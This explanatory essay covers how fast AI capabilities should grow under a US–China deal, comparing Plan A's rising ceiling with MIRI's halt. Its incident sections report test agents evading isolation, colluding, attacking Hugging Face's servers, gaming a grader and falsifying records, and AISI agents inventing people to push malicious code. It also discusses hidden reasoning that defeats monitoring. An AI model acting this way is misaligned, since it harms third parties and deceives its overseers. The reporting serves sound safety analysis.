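# How fast should AI capabilities grow under an international deal?

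## What would an international deal on the pace of AI do?

An international deal on the pace of AI would limit how fast frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, may improve, and would let each country check that the others comply. It would include at least the United States and China. No such deal exists. Its proponents expect that AI companies, if they keep competing as they do now, will build systems that nobody can reliably control before anyone knows how to make them safe. They disagree about how much progress to allow. Some would let AI improve in steps under shared rules, while others would stop frontier AI from advancing for decades.

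The most detailed plan for a controlled slowdown is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors call the course they recommend Plan A. Eight months earlier, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed a long halt.

### Why AI systems get better

An international deal would partly concern compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to figures cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's proposal.

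The rest is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give more capability from the same compute. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A single invention can bring a much faster drop. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A limit on compute alone therefore would not stop capabilities from growing, because developers could still build better systems every year with the chips they already have.

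Top-expert-level AI matches or beats the best human experts across fields. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI might move from the first level to the second quickly, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. Once AI systems do that research, they can help build better AI researchers, which help build still better ones. This self-reinforcing process is called an intelligence explosion.

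Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scher and colleagues cite median dates between 2028 and 2033 from independent experts, and think AI systems doing AI research might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. These are forecasts, and nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. The case for a deal rests on the view that governments would have too little time to respond if they waited to see one.

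### What governments would control

Chips are the obvious place to start, because only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. Most of the chips already in use sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, explains how the plan would use this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Washington and Beijing would order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they comply. They would also trace existing chips through the makers' sales records, which Plan A estimates would locate 98.5% of them. All these chips would then go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect.

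The monitoring equipment for those data centres is not ready, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to prepare. The interview with 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1%. If those figures are roughly right, money is a minor obstacle.

Once each side can see how the other is using its chips, the two can set rules for training. Plan A's main rule is a capability ceiling, the highest level of capability that the deal permits at a given time. The United States and China would raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell systems beneath it. The pace of AI would then depend on how much the parties raise the ceiling each time and how long they wait between increases.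 Each country would police its own companies and the others would verify the result, without a world regulator.

The plan would also require AI companies to publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, which is more than most people would expect of an arms-control treaty. Kokotajlo described this as "everything but the model weights" in Axios' *First look*, a report on the plan's launch. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model.) Conversations with customers would stay private. This openness would let outside researchers find unsafe practices. It would also let slower companies and countries catch up, which the plan presents as a benefit because it prevents a monopoly.

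The other provision covers what happens if the deal fails. The world would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so Kokotajlo estimates that a race that resumed later would run on ten or even a hundred times as much compute. This stock of compute and unused methods is usually called an overhang. Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the United States might build its new centres in Mongolia while China builds in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Governments would have to accept this vulnerability in advance, which is a lot to ask.

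### Plan A's timetable

In the scenario, the two powers strike their deal in 2029. In the early 2030s they raise the ceiling on AI capabilities fairly quickly, with development now taking place inside monitored data centres. From about 2035 they hold the ceiling at top-expert level. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when companies would have built it had governments not stepped in.

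The authors would pause AI at a level they think people can contain. Alexander gives two reasons for stopping at top-expert level. Such systems would be close enough to today's that current methods of alignment (giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) might still mostly work. If those methods failed, people could still fall back on control: locked-down data centres, AI systems from rival companies watching each other, and human monitors who investigate anything suspicious. The authors do not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence. During the pause, vast numbers of AI researchers would work on alignment under these controls.

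The length of the pause is uncertain, even though the scenario gives dates. Alexander speaks of about ten years of this work, while the scenario's dates leave about five. 80,000 Hours says the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander also says the intelligence explosion comes soon after 2040 only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI advisers say they need to. It seems best to read 2040 as an illustration of the plan going well.

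Even with the slowdown, people would see faster change than any earlier generation did. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% around 2032–33, governments then cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Plan A recommends all this but doesn't predict it, and puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if it did happen, he would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Others doubt the politics more than the engineering. A Semafor columnist liked the plan's optimism about growth but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set self-interest aside.

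### A halt, or a race

MIRI's proposal shares much of Plan A's machinery. Scher and colleagues would also have a coalition under American and Chinese leadership find the world's AI chips and put them under inspection. The difference lies in the ceiling, which would start low and stay there. Their terms are specific:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
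| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalent chips in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed in monitored facilities only |
| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would undermine verification | Prohibited |

The upper limit is less compute than was used to train some models that already existed when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model on that scale.

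The ban on research is the most contentious term, and it is included because better methods reduce the compute needed for training. The two training thresholds are a hundredfold apart. If methods improve threefold each year, then in a little over four years a system that now needs the prohibited amount of compute would need too little to be monitored. MIRI's team proposes checking compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, reasoning that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

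The halt might last decades. Conditions for lifting it could include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The coalition would also have to become global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without the rest of the world would gain perhaps a couple of years. They envisage export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and disruption of a rival's AI project if those fail.

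The AI Futures Project calls this kind of indefinite halt Plan S. Its Plan D is the opposite, a race to superintelligence under light-touch rules. Plans B and C fall between them. The marketing blog SmarterX summarizes Plan B as a US-led coalition fighting China for the lead, and Plan C as the United States using its lead for strong safety regulation.

MIRI made its case against racing in an earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The agenda rates a light-touch world as high-risk for both misuse and loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct). It rates a halt as low-risk for both, and for war, with a medium risk of locking in bad government. These ratings are judgements, and those for a halt assume that states have managed to put one in place. The agenda lists the difficulty of doing so separately, as a drawback.

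Alexander argues against simply choosing the longest halt available, because delay has its own risks. He says the two powers should go "as fast as possible without compromising on safety". If they go too fast, the world gets misaligned AI or a social upheaval it cannot absorb. If they go too slowly, the deal may collapse, as arms-control treaties have done, before anyone has used the extra time. A state that hid some chips may bring a covert project, a secret AI programme in breach of the deal, to the point of an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms may improve until a dangerous system fits on hardware that no inspector can track. Meanwhile, other dangers that AI could help with, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, keep growing. He thinks these risks leave room for a delay of a decade or two, perhaps somewhat more, but not for an open-ended one. Scher and colleagues partly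 agree, writing that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. But they think alignment may need decades, and they do not trust early AI researchers to shorten the wait.

### Where politics stands

As of early December 2026, no binding international deal limits the pace of AI. In September, Washington and Beijing announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

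Talks between the US and China became somewhat more concrete in the autumn, but they set no limit on AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

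Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. A deal like Plan A would need the two countries to manage the chip supply jointly, but they are now fighting over it. Their leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

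Wider efforts are at an even earlier stage. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The same article describes the accord that several technology executives signed in September, after Trump brought them together, as mainly self-regulation.

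Domestic rules may matter more for a deal than they seem to. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. The debate has moved quickly. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he asked companies to accept embedded outside evaluators, asked democratic governments and industry to regulate the pace together, and asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

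Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. His legislative proposals include an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. He would rather regulators block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI replied that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

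OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to Plan A's moving ceiling. Their proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improve, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. They suggested measuring the gap with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a fixed ceiling. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and suspend advanced AI development until regulators have safety rules in place, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

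## What does faster scaling put at risk?

Sanders and Casar's permanent ban on superintelligence and Amodei's waiting period between models deal with different dangers. The ban limits how capable AI becomes. A system that could outwit anyone who tried to switch it off would be dangerous whether companies built it in 2030 or 2060. The waiting period slows the growth in capabilities, which gives engineers more time to study each model. The same system could be much safer if its engineers had spent ten more years studying its predecessors.

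Slowing down reduces the danger only to the extent that speed causes it. If all of the danger came from the level of capability, a slower pace would only delay the harm, and preventing it would require a permanent ceiling. Kokotajlo thinks speed matters a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours, he expects that a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, because progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand.

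### How speed creates danger

An AI model's behaviour comes from training, not from code that engineers write line by line, so they discover much of it by testing and using the model. If they have less time between models, they will know less about each one when they start building on it.

AI systems that do AI research could widen this gap. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that they would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Models would improve faster, while companies' deliberations and society's understanding lagged behind. Each release would also bring a larger jump. If a company releases a model every six months and its research speeds up fourfold, each release will contain what used to be two years of progress. Ord worries that society would then lose the chance to learn from the ill effects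 of moderately powerful systems. He also points out that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

Faster scaling also leaves less time to repair a model before the next generation arrives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants independent investigators to trace serious misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Suppose a company needs three months to find a fault, trace it and retrain the model. If it builds a new generation every year, it can finish the repair long before the next one, but if it builds one every two months, the next generation will be running before the repair is ready and may have the same fault.

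Kokotajlo expects several such interruptions on the way to superintelligence. Developers may have to stop some training runs, reassess, and restart with a different design. They may also have to accept a safety tax, meaning they use more resources or lose some performance to get a safer system. This can also take time, since a safer method that needs more compute makes the training run longer. He doubts that a few months would be enough for all this. Some failures would not show up in testing, because a capable AI that knew its goals differed from its makers' could hide this until it no longer had to. Extra months help with such failures only if researchers learn how to detect them.

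A safeguard that works at one level of capability may also fail at the next. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that alignment might get worse as systems improve, because they would act more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options that their training never covered, and generalize from that training in stranger ways. Containment may also fail as capabilities grow. Plan A treats it as reliable only up to top-expert level, even with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. When capabilities rise in small steps, engineers can test each safeguard on a slightly stronger system before they depend on it. If the steps are large, capabilities may pass the point where a safeguard fails before engineers test it again.

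Governments and courts would also have to cope with the results of faster scaling. AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought. Legislatures would not speed up to match. Faster research could also change the balance between rivals. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Ord thinks such gaps would make a winner-take-all contest more likely, which would give everyone another reason to hurry.

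### The Hugging Face incident

Some of these problems have already appeared on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps) had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but some found an unauthorized way to exchange messages and get online.

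OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, although a few refused.

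The agents only wanted to pass a test, but many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating. But they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's grader did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

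The timeline matters more for the question of pace, because the agents moved faster than OpenAI responded. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. By 11 July, three days later and about six weeks after the OpenAI team first noticed the messages, they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July.

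OpenAI had better safeguards, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both checks afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. Even so, they suggest that the failure was as much organizational as technical. A slower pace would not by itself have put the monitoring in place, though it would have given staff more time to notice that it was missing.

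The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. It called the incident a "warning shot".

### The UK institute's tests

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident with a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm.

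These results don't show that AI agents misbehave about 8% of the time. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a badly written prompt made the agent think that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also broke the rules in runs where the task had one. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were contacting real people.

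One of AISI's explanations directly supports the argument about speed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". So even before anyone builds a superintelligence, models can change faster than a safety institute reviews decisions that were reasonable when it made them.

Neither incident was a full loss of control, because people could still correct the systems. OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the model chiefly responsible. Wijk and colleagues found agents working hard to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would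 have done something worse in other circumstances. The incidents show that present systems can work together towards a goal their operators never wanted and deceive people along the way, but not that such systems seek power or could keep it if people tried to take it back.

As AI systems do more work more quickly, their overseers will increasingly need other AI systems to find out what happened. The investigation of the attack already relied on one. The agents had left more material than three people could read in six days on site, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

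### How fast would a race go?

All these problems get worse if AI research starts to feed on itself. The most careful attempt to measure this comes from nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has a strength, meaning the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when

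return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. When the return is below one, each improvement still helps to produce the next, but efficiency growth slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

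Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%, according to a rough calculation from engineers' reports. So the effect of AI capability on AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

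That gap offers limited reassurance because the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues put the last link, the effect of algorithms on capability, at about 6.5. If the return to research is about one, the threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or roughly 15%. But the estimates they collect of algorithmic progress in frontier systems range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research inputs grow threefold a year, the low estimate would put the threshold near 18% and the high one near 7%. At 7%, the loop would already be sustaining itself. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the threshold depends on numbers that AI companies have but outsiders mostly lack.

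The 9% figure is also shaky. In one METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview was about four times. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these numbers measures how much faster research moved, since an engineer can write eight times as much code and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

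Bottlenecks of this kind could stop an acceleration. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the possible causes. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without improving much at anything else. The two economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

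The start of runaway AI self-improvement might not be visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process a little like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that shows whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next development cycle. The number can rise above one before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid while the number stays below one, if it comes from other sources. A government that waited for a sudden jump could act too late in the first case, and in the second it could keep waiting while capabilities rose without one.

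If the loop does take hold, capability could rise extremely steeply. Many models make the speed of improvement proportional to capability raised to some power. When that power is above one, capability in these models reaches infinity at a definite date, which nobody takes literally but which represents such a steep rise. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to such a point within six years.

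Ord thinks that this kind of growth is harder to get than the models imply. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes a better AI to help build a still better one. Growth can only become infinite if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and real training runs and experiments take time, though growth could still be faster than exponential. A rule like Amodei's waiting period would set a minimum generation time, which would prevent infinite growth. It would still allow very large jumps in each generation, which was roughly Yoon's complaint.

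People inside the companies expect AI research to be automated soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of that year at 60%, according to a preprint by Lermen (2026). Such predictions help companies raise money, so it is reasonable to discount them somewhat. But Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, calls his own view reluctant and doubts that society is ready, and Pachocki has urged "extreme caution" over the pace, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Automated research would not guarantee an explosion. In the economists' model, even if AI did all the work, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

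### The case against slowing down

Some well-informed people expect much less dramatic progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that each round of self-improvement loses some of its gains to friction. As a company puts more agents and compute into a problem, the agents repeat more of each other's work. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though he still foresees changes big enough to destabilize society within a few years.

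If progress stays gradual, a deal adds much less safety. Each model would be only a little stronger than the last, so most faults would appear while they were still small, and companies could fix them along the way. If superintelligence is also decades away, governments would be restricting useful technology to avert a danger that later governments, knowing more, could handle. Those restrictions could do serious harm. Alexander, who favours a slowdown, writes that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that even small doses cause avoidable poverty and death. He concedes that if AI leads only to a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

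Supporters of a deal can answer that gradual progress may still be too fast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of ordinary development, in a year when the best available estimate put the feedback loop below its threshold. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and turn out safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Kokotajlo says people have often predicted that deep learning was about to stall, and that developers got past each barrier within a couple of years. That record is reason to doubt the next such prediction, but developers could still meet a barrier they can't get past.

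The sceptics' case is much stronger against an immediate halt than against a ceiling that rises. A ceiling at top-expert level would hold back very little if companies were decades away from reaching it, though the parties would still have to pay for inspections, give up commercial secrets and spend political effort that they could have used elsewhere. MIRI's limit, however, would take effect at once, and the world would suffer its downsides even if the danger never came.

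## How could slower scaling hold back safety research?

MIRI's limit would also hold back safety research, because researchers would have little more than today's AI systems to help them and to study for as long as the halt lasted. One of Plan A's authors therefore argues that a longer slowdown is not always safer. This author thinks the length of a slowdown matters less than safety effort, which is the amount of useful safety research that people and AI systems finish before anyone builds superintelligence.

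A slowdown produces more safety effort if AI systems are capable enough to do much of the research and if researchers can study the kind of system that companies will eventually build. It should also leave developers room to spend the extra time and resources that safety measures require. A ten-year pause that does badly on these three counts could achieve less than a five-year pause that does well.

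### Effort instead of years

An invented example shows how the shorter pause could win. Suppose that each researcher's useful effort equals

years × research multiplier from AI × share of the work that still applies to the final system.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one deal freezes AI at today's level for ten years, and that AI help multiplies each researcher's output by 1.5. Each researcher then does the equivalent of 15 years of unaided work. A second deal lets AI advance further, then pauses it for five years at a level where it multiplies output by 6, which gives the equivalent of 30 years. Suppose also that only half of the work on today's systems still applies to the systems that companies finally build, while all of the work from the later pause does. The ten-year freeze then yields 7.5 useful years of work per researcher, a quarter of what the five-year pause yields.

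The result depends heavily on the sixfold multiplier. If people had to spend so long checking the AI's work that the multiplier fell to 3, the five-year pause would yield 15 researcher-years, no more than the freeze did before the discount. The example also leaves out the danger of building the more capable systems.

Plan A expresses hope for multipliers far above six. The co-author who makes the case for safety effort thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. With a billion honest, human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people, he thinks the work could plausibly take a few years. At a hundred times human speed, 300 years of progress would take three years, but 3,000 would take thirty, unless the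 number of researchers also helped. Waiting for experiments would slow the research further. So a decade could be more than enough or far too short, even with very capable AI assistants.

The discount for relevance is just as uncertain. The co-author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer. Safety researchers would have spent it studying systems that the field was about to abandon, and would have had to discard most of their work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, who doubts that a pause is feasible, argues that problems are much easier to solve once you know what they are, and that it is hard to guess what a model ten times more powerful will do.

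Slower scaling would hold back some safety researchers much less. Another commenter says that large amounts of compute are basically useless for the kind of work that MIRI and a few researchers outside the big companies do, and will probably remain so for decades. If alignment depends mainly on ideas from that kind of work, rather than on experiments with the latest model, a low ceiling would do little harm to safety research and a long halt looks much better. But researchers need access to systems like the ones that will eventually be dangerous if alignment depends mainly on finding and fixing faults in particular systems. This disagreement explains much of the difference between Plan A and MIRI's proposal.

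Extra decades could also bring help unrelated to AI. In the same discussion, one critic would use them to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could decide whether to build superintelligence. A Plan A author replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 years, probably much longer, and that smarter people might just race faster. Another critic hopes that in a century the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are today. Counting researcher-years leaves out such benefits, and someone who expects them will reasonably put more weight on time.

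### Room for safer designs

Kokotajlo compares safety taxes to the cost of seat belts and airbags. A car without them is cheaper, but making a safe car requires spending something on safety.

Keeping an AI model's reasoning readable may make it less capable for the same compute. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of trouble. Developers could instead build models that do more of this reasoning internally, in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which AI researchers call "neuralese". These models might be more capable because they wouldn't have to put every intermediate thought into words, but developers would lose one of the most useful ways to monitor them.

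A company in a race might switch to hidden reasoning, which nobody can read, even if its staff thought this was dangerous, because a rival that switched first could pull ahead. Under a verified deal, the parties could ban hidden reasoning and use extra compute to recover the lost performance. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that companies will have no reason to hurry towards hidden reasoning once they no longer have to race.

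This argument supports a deal, but not fast scaling under it. It also matters for how governments should write the rules. A limit on training compute, like MIRI's, could forbid a safer design just because it needs more compute, even if the resulting system is no more capable than one the rules allow. A limit on capability would permit the safer design.

### One author's odds

The same co-author has put numbers on how much the quality of a slowdown matters:

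| Course | Estimated chance of a great future |
| --- | --- |
| A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A | 95% |
| A crude, uniform ten-year slowdown | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The crude version sets harsh compute limits and doesn't exempt safety research, because regulators can't tell it apart from capabilities work. On these figures, a crude slowdown beats no slowdown by 30 percentage points, and a well-run slowdown beats a crude one by 45. The co-author also thinks a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments manage badly, could leave the world worse off. It could use up the political will for a pause and a leading country's head start, while compute for a later race piled up. Even so, the co-author thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

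These are one person's judgements. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, whereas a 95% chance of a great future leaves at most 5% for catastrophe and merely disappointing futures combined. The two may have somewhat different situations in mind, since the 95% applies only if everyone follows the scenario for the full ten years, and is not the chance that signing the deal would lead to a great future. The ranking of the three courses is easier to defend than the numbers, but it still depends on AI systems being able to do useful safety research.

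### What AI researchers can do now

Anthropic has tested AI agents on safety problems where a computer can score the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

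Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method and test it with about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed, so raising honest answers from 60% to 80% would score one half. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

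For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that safety research carries over from one system to the next, although a decade of progress would probably change far more about AI than its size.

The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and each had up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped. But Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour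 to run, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At that price, a safety team could try far more ideas than it can now.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what counted as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that also ran Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

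They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read widely, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, which most of the project's collaborators had not expected. But their scientific judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly and presented the weak negative results as findings. In the study of personalities, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both used less than half of their budget for model use.

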